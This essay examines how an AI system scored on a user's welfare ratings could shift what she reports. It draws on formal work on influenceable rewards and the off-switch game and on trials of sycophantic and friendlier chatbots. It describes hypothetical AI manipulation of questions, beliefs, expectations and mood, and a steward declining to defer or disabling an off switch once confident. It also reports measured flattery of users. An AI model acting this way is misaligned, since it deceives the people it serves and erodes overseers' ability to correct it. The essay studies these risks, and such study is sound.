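A steward that talks to Ruth every day can change what she says about her life as well as record it. This matters most if somebody scores the steward on her answers. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measures of human flourishing as the test of success for AI systems, and warns that very capable systems could turn small errors in their objectives into large distortions. Suppose the company behind Ruth's steward asks her to rate her life from 0 to 10 every Sunday, and trains the steward to raise the number.

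The steward could do this honestly, by getting her to her sister's house or having a doctor treat her pain. It could also produce an induced shift, a change in a person's reports, or in the standard behind them, caused by the system those reports are used to judge.

### Four ways to raise the number without improving her circumstances

The simplest way to change a report is to change the question. "You've had a nice week, haven't you?" invites a higher number than "How was your week?", and so does a reminder that low numbers bring an inspector. Ruth's opinion of her life stays the same, so if she says 7 when she would have said 5, her report has become less accurate. She need not be lying, because people often have a range in mind rather than an exact number, and the wording can push them towards one end of it. *Constructive Alignment* represents this influence separately in its equations,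 with one symbol for what the AI does and another for how it presents information and asks for answers. Designers and institutions control the second, but a steward that wrote its own Sunday question would control both.

The steward could also change what Ruth believes. If it tells her that her sister is well when the sister is in hospital, Ruth may accurately report her feelings as a 7, but those feelings rest on a falsehood. A hedonist would have to admit that her life is going better, at least until she finds out. Changing beliefs isn't always deceptive, since true good news also raises her rating.

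If the steward told Ruth about other stroke patients every week, always choosing people worse off than her, she might come to expect less and rate the same afternoons at 8. The steward would have caused a response shift, and her answer would still be sincere.

Finally, the steward could change the feeling directly. It orders Ruth's medicine, and a different pill might lift her mood without changing anything else. Her report would be sincere, and it would accurately describe how she feels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes experiments in which rats preferred electrical brain stimulation to what they needed to survive, and mothers abandoned their pups for it. If the rats could have rated their own welfare, they would presumably have rated it highly. But a doctor who treats depression also changes a feeling directly, and most people think that is good.

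A perfect lie detector would catch Ruth only if she knowingly gave a false answer under pressure. To detect the other changes, someone would have to find out why the number rose.

### A reward function that the AI's own actions can alter

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. It has states (Ruth is at home, or at her sister's), actions (book a driver, do nothing), probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. The reward function stays fixed throughout.

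Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, so the same afternoon may be worth 3 to Ruth in one cognitive state and 8 in another. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* when the person is in cognitive state *θ*, leads to state *s′* and cognitive state *θ′*.

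In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates a round of being left alone 10 and a round of conspiracy theories −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who rates being left alone −100 and conspiracy theories 100. Over ten rounds, leaving Bob alone totals 100, while showing him conspiracy theories every round totals 800 (−100 once, then 100 nine times). Showing him conspiracy theories every round gives the higher total whenever there are three or more rounds.

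The system can learn to convert Bob without anyone designing it to. Its developers may think of his ratings as coming from one fixed function, but Bob changes, and the training method adds up his ratings the same way whether he gave them before or after a change. Changing Bob is therefore another way for an action to affect later rewards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on people's clicks do something very similar, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

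Anyone who defends the conversion by saying that a Bob who gets 100 from every round is better off must assume that the two Bobs' ratings share a scale and that adding them makes sense. Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob, if he knew how the sum worked, could protect himself by giving conspiracy theories a much lower rating. The believer could respond with a much higher one, and the two could keep escalating forever.

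The incentive to change the person can grow the further ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person has one of two possible standards and cannot return to the old one after adopting the new one. If the changed person's long-run average rating can exceed the best average possible for the unchanged person, then every optimal policy over a long enough period will change her. For example, a steward planning over twenty years could accept one miserable spring if she would then report an 8 every Sunday instead of a 7.

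Planning only for the short term doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets more attention at first but later reduces people's trust in the recommendations, so a system that plans one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

### Eight answers to whose standard counts

Bob's trouble seems to come from letting each version of him rate the rounds he lives through. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose standard they use to rate the AI's actions, and test them on several small cases. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her every time. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if his AI assistant motivated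 him to take it up. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so the two share a column below.

| Objective | Whose standard counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each moment | Changes them | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The standard the person ends with | Changes them | Pushes him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The standard the person starts with | Leaves them alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
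| Natural shifts reward | The standard the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Leaves them alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at each moment, but the AI may not alter how standards develop | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, looking one step ahead | Leaves them alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
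| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging by Bob's final standard is the most dangerous choice for him. It favours converting him even if there is only one round, because he rates the result only after becoming a believer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the common practice of training chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers, which may reward flattery.

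A system that follows the initial standard protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will maintain his belief and restore it if he begins to doubt. It also makes Derek a poet to satisfy an ambition he no longer has, although he is miserable and rates each further round at −10. Margo's case involves a similar conflict, between her earlier wishes and her present contentment.

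Using the standards people would have developed without the AI allows for ordinary growth, but it gives up on the AI helping anyone grow further. It also requires guessing how a person would have lived without the AI. One could base that guess on Ruth's decades before the steward, but there would be almost nothing to base it on for Ines, who has had a steward since birth. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models changing values across whole populations. Ines's case arises at that scale because everyone she knows grew up the same way.

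The constrained objective rules out influence altogether. A steward that followed it strictly couldn't introduce Ruth to a choir if singing might change what she wanted from her week. The myopic objective would allow the introduction but give the steward little reason to prefer it to something that pleased her more today, even if she would have made friends there by the summer. A privileged standard works well if the designers choose the right one, but how to choose it is the question they were trying to answer. Derek's case shows that even a fixed standard can lead an AI to change the person who holds it, because getting what he wants changes him so that he no longer wants it.

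ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy only if every standard the person could come to have rates it at least as high as inaction, and then excludes any policy that another acceptable one improves on. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. It is also unclear what inaction means for a steward that already pays Ruth's bills, since her electricity supplier would soon cut her off if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an inaction baseline is hard to define in practice.

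These are all toy cases in which the AI knows exactly how people will change and how they will rate the results. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Still, a real steward would be in a worse position because it would have to estimate everything that Carroll and colleagues assume the AI knows.

### Two women who both say 8

Suppose a steward can either improve a lonely woman's circumstances or lower her expectations. If it improves her circumstances, her standard will hardly move, so she will rate her life at 7 by both her old standard and her new one. If it lowers her expectations, her life will rate 3 by her old standard and 8 by her new one. A steward that maximises her final report will therefore lower her expectations. It would improve her circumstances if it judged by her old standard instead, which seems to be the right one to use.

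Suppose a woman became paralysed five years ago. She has since found different work, made new friends and taken up painting, and she says her life is an 8. By the standard she had before the injury, when she thought a life without climbing was hardly worth living, it is a 3. A steward applying the rule that protected the lonely woman would dismiss the paralysed woman's report in favour of the judgment of someone who had never lived with paralysis, and it makes little difference that this person was her younger self.

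The two women have the same scores, 3 and 8, so no formula that uses only those scores can distinguish between them. For example, both have an average of 5.5 and a lower score of 3.

A rule could also use information beyond the two numbers, such as which other outcomes were possible. The lonely woman could have reached a 7 by her old standard, whereas perhaps the paralysed woman could not have after her injury. That would distinguish the two women, but not Bob and Diana, who have the same options, scores and consequences at every step. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch, though others would call that paternalistic. No single objective can satisfy someone who wants both, because it will treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a case has a right answer, the mathematics alone may not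 identify it.

The missing information is what caused each woman's standard to change. The paralysed woman reached hers through years of trying things out among people who gained nothing from her saying 8, while the lonely woman reached hers because a steward judged by her answers taught her to expect less so that she would say 8. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and ignore others, and that developers can't tell which to follow without understanding what caused them.

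The history would have to show whether the influence behind the change worked through true information, whether the person had a chance to try the alternatives, and whether whoever influenced her stood to gain from a higher score. Knowing that somebody else caused the change isn't enough, since a good physiotherapist may have had a large part in how the paralysed woman now sees her life, and Diana's trainer certainly caused her change of mind. In the steward's case, most of the relevant records would be its own.

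*Constructive Alignment* proposes a further check, called reflective endorsement, which tests whether the person would have preferred an available alternative, judging by the standard she ends up with. This could expose a steward that had only taught the lonely woman to expect less, since she might still say that she would have liked more company. But the steward would pass if it had taught her to dislike company, as the fox came to dislike grapes, because she would then say no. The paper combines this check with others, including limits on manipulation.

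Designers could include the history in a formal model without much mathematical difficulty. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary model with a fixed reward function can express any objective of the kind they study, provided that each state contains a full record of everything before it. But the proof starts from a given objective, so designers can't use it to decide which histories should give a new standard authority. The record would also need to include what the AI did, because a record of the scores alone would again be the same for Bob and Diana.

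### Assistance games and the off switch

A steward has an incentive to change people's welfare reports when its goal is to raise the reported number. In an assistance game, by contrast, the AI's goal is whatever the person values, which it doesn't know at first and must learn from her behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that this kind of assistance depends on the AI staying uncertain about its objective.

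In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot considering a plan can carry it out without permission, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

In Ruth's case, the steward plans to book the day centre. Suppose the booking is worth 10 to her if she is doing badly and −20 if she is content, and the steward thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is doing badly. Booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the steward asks and Ruth knows what is good for her, she will agree if she is doing badly and refuse if she is content, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 on average. That is 4 more than booking without asking, because her refusals prevent an average harm of 0.2 × 20.

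Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person chooses rationally, a robot designed to do what is best for her never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the plan would be good or bad for her. The robot doesn't need a separate rule to obey her, because it can infer from her refusal that the plan was a mistake.

This is evidential deference, and it lasts only while the evidence is useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Ruth's refusal therefore counts as evidence of what she prefers, but does not itself give her any authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes such evidence from authority by saying that a mandate is more than an inferred preference.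 If the steward had an equally good way to find out what was best for Ruth, it would have no reason, within the game, to ask her.

### How confidence weakens deference

As the steward grows more certain that Ruth is doing badly, it gains less by asking her. At 99 per cent certainty, asking is worth 9.9 and booking without asking is worth 9.7. At 100 per cent, the two are worth the same.

These figures assume that Ruth never makes a mistake. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however she is really doing. At 80 per cent confidence, asking is still better, scoring 6.8 against 4 for booking without asking. But above about 95 per cent confidence, the steward does better by not asking. If she is wrong one time in five, that threshold falls to about 89 per cent. A steward that spent years learning about her might well pass either threshold.

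Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the plan gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and her choices closely follow what is good for her. It is less worthwhile when the robot expects the stakes to be high and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

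The paper's example of where deference should stop is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The paper adds that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, but its formula contains no term for adulthood. Ruth and her healthy neighbour might both look rather like the toddler to a steward far more capable than any human.

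The steward also has to know how often Ruth makes mistakes, which it can't work out from her behaviour alone. If she turns down the day centre ten times, she may dislike the place, or she may want company and keep misjudging how to get it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are, so designers have to make an assumption about one of them. It also cites work by Carey showing that an AI with mistaken assumptions about either may resist correction, even in a framework built to prevent this. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not defer because it may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

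Designers could try to keep the steward permanently unsure, but this would make it less useful, because it would keep asking the person it serves about routine matters such as the gas bill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerated doubt reduces that good further when the robot has many plans to choose from, as a steward running a household would. Too little doubt would make the steward hard to correct.

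Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Ruth's steward already has many other sources in its statistical model of her.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI knows things the person doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is older or newer, but not which version of the operating system the computer runs. The user knows only the version. Older code fails harmlessly on the newer version, but newer code crashes the older one. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run older code without asking and to ask before running newer code. This is worth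 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if it always asks. The user benefits here from being asked less often, much as Ruth would if the steward stopped checking with her about every bill.

Their general result is more worrying for Ruth. If the AI observes everything that the person observes, there is always a best policy in which it never asks. Ruth's main advantage over the steward is that she feels her own afternoons and it doesn't, so in this model its reason to ask her depends on her feelings being private. Garber and colleagues also show that the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

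### When the steward can shape the signal

Assistance games remove the incentive for one kind of induced shift. If the steward pressured Ruth into agreeing to everything, asking her would be worth only 4, the same as not asking, because it could no longer learn from her answers when the plan was a mistake. A steward that the company scored on her answers would benefit from her constant agreement, but one that wanted what was good for her would lose useful information.

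The incentive can return when neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that even the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes. If people act only on the immediate results of their choices, the assistant may interfere to find out what they prefer. That incentive disappears if people act optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences. This is a good argument for letting Ruth speak to her steward in her own words as well as give it a number.

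*The Shutdown Problem* covers artificial agents in general, not only those in assistance games. Its theorems show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Carroll and colleagues' finding about long planning periods is similar, but concerns the rating rather than a shutdown button.

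The off-switch game also leaves out actions by the steward that change what Ruth wants. Suppose the steward could first make her dissatisfied with her window, so that the day centre would be worth 10 to her whether or not she had been content before. Booking it would then be worth 10 by her new standard, more than the 8 the steward gets by asking. But the booking would still be worth only 4 on average by the standard she has today, so asking would be better. The game provides no way to choose between these figures, because it fixes what the plan is worth to her before the steward moves.

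*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is anything fixed for the AI to learn. It distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one at all, and notes that a function inferred from her past behaviour may stop applying once the AI changes her surroundings. Ruth may have no settled view about spending her afternoons with strangers. If so, the steward can't discover one by asking her, and taking her to the day centre to find out will help to form one.

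## Trials and usage records of AI systems that affect what people report

The formal models describe how an AI could change people's reports if it had the means and a reason. Millions of people already discuss their health, jobs and relationships with chatbots, so researchers can measure some of what happens to their answers. These chatbots aren't stewards, since they don't pay anyone's bills or choose anyone's carers, and a user who dislikes one can stop using it. If they still change what people report, a steward with more contact and more power probably could too.

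Much of this evidence consists of approval ratings, which are easily mistaken for welfare reports. Someone who clicks thumbs-up after talking to a chatbot, or scores a conversation 80 out of 100 for being engaging, is judging the conversation. She may give a high rating on a terrible day, or a low one on a happy day because the chatbot got a train time wrong. People also tend to give these ratings before they know how the advice has turned out, and many users never give any. If Ruth gave her steward top marks every evening, that would suggest she enjoyed talking to it. This is some evidence about her welfare, but only about a small part of her day, whereas the Sunday question is about her life.

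### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The most detailed trial collected both kinds of answer from the same people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the language model Llama sought a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding it made the chatbot joke, express emotions and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The method gave them five strengths of friendliness, and users could not easily undo its effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

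The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later, bringing the total number of participants to 3,534.

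The answers were mixed. The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except for the health scores.

| What participants reported | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7 points higher on average | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference | Stable |
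| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points more positive | The boost faded |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with the friendlier versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with the friendlier versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |
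| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference | Measured only before and after |

The friendlier versions lost some of their lead in engagement as people tired of them and came to like the colder versions more. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train chatbots on people's judgements of single conversations, where a friendly manner looks best.

Sadness at parting, which the researchers call separation distress, rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, they could spend a little more time to say goodbye to it, and 44 per cent did. Those people had reported much more sadness than those who did not (66 points against 36), so participants were probably not answering carelessly.

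The health scores came from established questionnaires about well-being, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The trial was large enough for its null result to be informative. For emotional health, the uncertainty ranged from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Either end of that range is about a tenth of the lasting loss of life satisfaction that Lucas found among people with moderate or severe disabilities.

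Everyone in that comparison talked to a chatbot all month, however, so it shows only that the friendly manner had no detectable benefit. To find out whether the conversations themselves helped, Kirk and colleagues had to compare their participants with people from a separate trial who had a single session, and people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Emotional health was about the same after a month of personal conversations as after a single session, and slightly better after a month of policy debates. Debating policy may have helped, but the two trials may also have attracted slightly different volunteers.

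### The report a steward should have followed

Suppose Ruth's steward could talk to her each evening in a warm or a businesslike manner, and wanted to defer to her about which was better. It would choose warmth if it followed her rating of the first conversation. Her rating a month later would probably still favor warmth, but much less strongly. Her view of how helpful the conversations were would give it no reason to prefer one manner over the other.

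Her sadness when the conversations stopped would be harder to interpret. People miss friends who are good for them, so the sadness alone might count in favour of the warm manner. In the trial, though, people grew sadder about parting while feeling less and less understood, which one wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship. When Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their answers changed, 45 per cent came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder about losing it. Another 23 per cent felt sadder about losing it although they liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

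Only the health questionnaires asked participants how they were doing in general, so those were the trial's welfare reports. A steward that deferred to them would have had no reason to favor either a warm or a cold manner. The lift in mood after a few minutes' conversation also counts, as a hedonist might point out, but it was small and it faded. So little was at stake for Ruth's welfare that the steward could let her have whichever manner she preferred.

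But the chatbot had changed the preference. Participants who used a friendlier version for the month ended it more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjusting for their inclination at the start. In the single-session trial, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. Repeated contact seems to have created some of the demand for more contact, much as the AI in the formal example made Bob want conspiracy theories, though far more mildly. Ruth could state her preference before the evenings began, when the steward's manner had not yet influenced it, but she would then be choosing between two things she had never tried.

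The experiment used a model much weaker than the best current systems. To test how common its friendlier manner is, Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model fell about halfway between unaltered Llama and the version that participants found most engaging. The friendliest version was less popular than that one, so developers who followed users' ratings would not make their models that friendly.

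### Flattery, quarrels and satisfaction with friends

Researchers call a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users and flattering them "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

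Two experiments then tested the effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. An agreeable version of the chatbot was told to treat their conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and a critical version was told to treat it as the opposite. Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People praised the two versions for objectivity about equally often.

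Nobody knows who was at fault in those 800 quarrels, so the experiment can't show that the agreeable chatbot made people's judgements less accurate. But each version took the side it had been given, whatever the quarrel was about, so the difference between the two groups can't be due to the chatbots responding to how participants had behaved. Cheng and colleagues asked people immediately afterwards what they were willing to do, but did not follow up to see whether they apologised.

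A more serious limitation is that the comparison was with a critical chatbot, not a neutral one. Agreement might have made people surer of themselves, criticism might have made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version, and its results suggest that the criticism mattered. Participants felt more certain of their views after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a challenging one, but not reliably more certain than after talking to a neutral one. In a separate 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, people did not blame the other person more after a single conversation with the sycophantic version than after one with the neutral version.

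The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to showing that a chatbot can change how people rate a part of their own lives. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of the three versions of the chatbot or were in a group without one. Those who had the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who had the neutral one, reporting 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others, so the researchers infer that their perception of those dealings had changed. On this account, people judge their friends, who need things explained, by a higher standard after talking to a chatbot that understands everything immediately.

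If that is right, the chatbot induced a response shift that nobody designed it to produce. Participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this statistically accounted for much of the drop in satisfaction, which supports this reading. But the friendships themselves may also have got worse. The sycophantic version gave more self-centred advice, and its users said they were more likely to act on what it told them. Someone who followed that advice could spend as much time with her friends as before but quarrel with them more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need reports from the friends too.

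The effect was small, and it is more likely to be a fluke because satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. The three chatbot styles did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being. The direction of the shift still matters for a steward. The formal models mostly concern an AI that raises a person's rating of her life, but here people rated the flattering chatbot more highly and reported less satisfaction with their social lives. A company that asked Ruth only how satisfied she was with her steward would miss the second change. The steward could even accurately record that she preferred its company if she began calling her sister less often because the calls had come to seem like hard work.

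Letting people choose doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 55 per cent said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Following advice and growing closer to the adviser

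A steward can also affect people's lives by advising them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group. The control group's figure suggests either that chatbots give a lot of advice about hobbies or that people count very small changes as following advice. Even among people who had rated their problems as very severe, 62 per cent said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

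The advice had no comparable effect on how participants felt. Well-being fell temporarily among people who had received personal advice, and in the longer run did not differ from the control group's. People whose chatbot had access to their personal details reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not. Because the control group also talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only one conversation, and a single talk about a career is unlikely to change someone's well-being three weeks later.

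Comparing these results with the trial of friendlier chatbots shows why the timing of a steward's questions matters. A friendly manner briefly improved people's mood, and personal advice briefly lowered their well-being, but the researchers detected neither difference weeks later. If, right after each conversation, Ruth's steward asked how she was and learned from her answers, it would learn to be charming and to avoid difficult subjects. Asking on an ordinary day would give it a better idea of whether doing either made any difference to her life.

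The steward will also be talking to Ruth for years, so it matters how people's answers change with familiarity. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the participant, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the chatbot from day to day and rated it as more competent and useful, but these increases were similar in all three groups, so repeated exposure mattered more than whether the chatbot had any information about the person.

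The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the increase may have come from the daily topics or from growing used to the questions. The results also cover only participants who finished all five days. About one in ten had dropped out after the first session, and they may have liked the chatbot less. Five days of results are also weak evidence about longer use. In the four-week trial, people felt less understood by their chatbot over time.

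Personalisation had some narrower effects. After the five days, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The exception was the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so is harder to use as a substitute for a person. They also counted how many personal details people revealed. The count rose fastest in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but that group did not rate its conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. This finding was exploratory, and people can reveal many details without being intimate, but it may mean that they don't notice how much more they tell a chatbot that remembers them.

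The similarity between the three groups suggests a problem for anyone testing a steward. Suppose a company gave half its customers one version of the steward and half another, then compared their Sunday answers. If having any steward changed how people rated their lives, the ratings in both halves would shift together and the comparison would not reveal the change. The company would need to compare its customers with people who had no steward. That is possible in Ruth's generation but would not be in Ines's, because everyone would have one.

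### How far an AI could go if it set out to persuade

None of the chatbots in these trials had the goal of making people say that their lives were going well. Research on persuasion gives some idea of what a system with that goal could do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

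The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence that AI systems can influence people in general, but it did not measure what people said about their own welfare. Ruth might be harder to persuade about her life than about a charity, because she can compare what the steward tells her with how she feels. But she relies on the steward and has contact with it every day, whereas a canvasser has only a few minutes with a stranger. Keeping her personal history from the steward might not protect her much. According to Akbulut and colleagues, an earlier study of political persuasion led by Hackenburg found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little compared with the model's size and how its developers had trained it.

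### Approval in real conversations

Trials can show that a chatbot affected people's answers, but they involve paid volunteers who talk about set topics for a few weeks. Usage records cover people who came to the chatbot for their own reasons, some of them in serious trouble. But nobody assigned those people at random, so it is much harder to separate cause from effect.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI classifiers rather than people read the conversations and looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude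 might confirm that a user's colleagues were spying on him, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a romantic message that a user sent word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1 per cent of those about software. A steward's conversations with Ruth would be mostly about relationships and lifestyle.

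To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people who ask about relationships rate generously.

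The ratings don't show that users liked the risky element itself. A man who asks Claude to write a difficult message to his wife may be pleased because the message is well written. The records can't show how he would have rated the conversation if Claude had first asked him what he wanted to say to her. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusually delighted or annoyed. The safest conclusion is that users didn't find these conversations off-putting at the time, so a developer who relied on their ratings would get no warning of the risk.

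High approval need not make a chatbot worse, because developers usually don't train on raw ratings alone. Many train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it, so it neither discouraged such replies nor encouraged them as users' ratings might have.

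### Harms that users notice and harms they don't

Some of the rated conversations showed signs that harm had occurred. In these, approval was still above average when users had apparently come to hold false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when they had made judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their own values.

A person who has adopted a false belief thinks it is true, so she has no reason to rate the conversation poorly. In the December conversations, most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy still believed in it at the end, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. By contrast, someone who sends a message that Claude wrote, sees it go badly and thinks "that wasn't me" knows something went wrong and can say so. This suggests that people can report a harm once they have recognised it, but their reports will miss a harm that consists partly in not recognising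 it.

However, the method itself produces some of this split. The classifiers couldn't observe users' values, so they often counted a judgement or action as harmful because the user had expressed regret about it. People who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. A user who sent a message that betrayed his values but never had second thoughts would not have been counted among the harmed, and his thumbs-up would have gone into the general average. The low ratings therefore show that people who notice an AI has led them to act against their values are willing to say so, but not that people usually notice.

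The same limitation affects the rates of harm the researchers found. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found signs of actual harm through false beliefs in 0.048 per cent and through actions in 0.018 per cent, and no sign of harm to value judgements. Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that there was none, because they could see only one conversation at a time and someone may recognise this harm only years later, as with losing oneself in a relationship.

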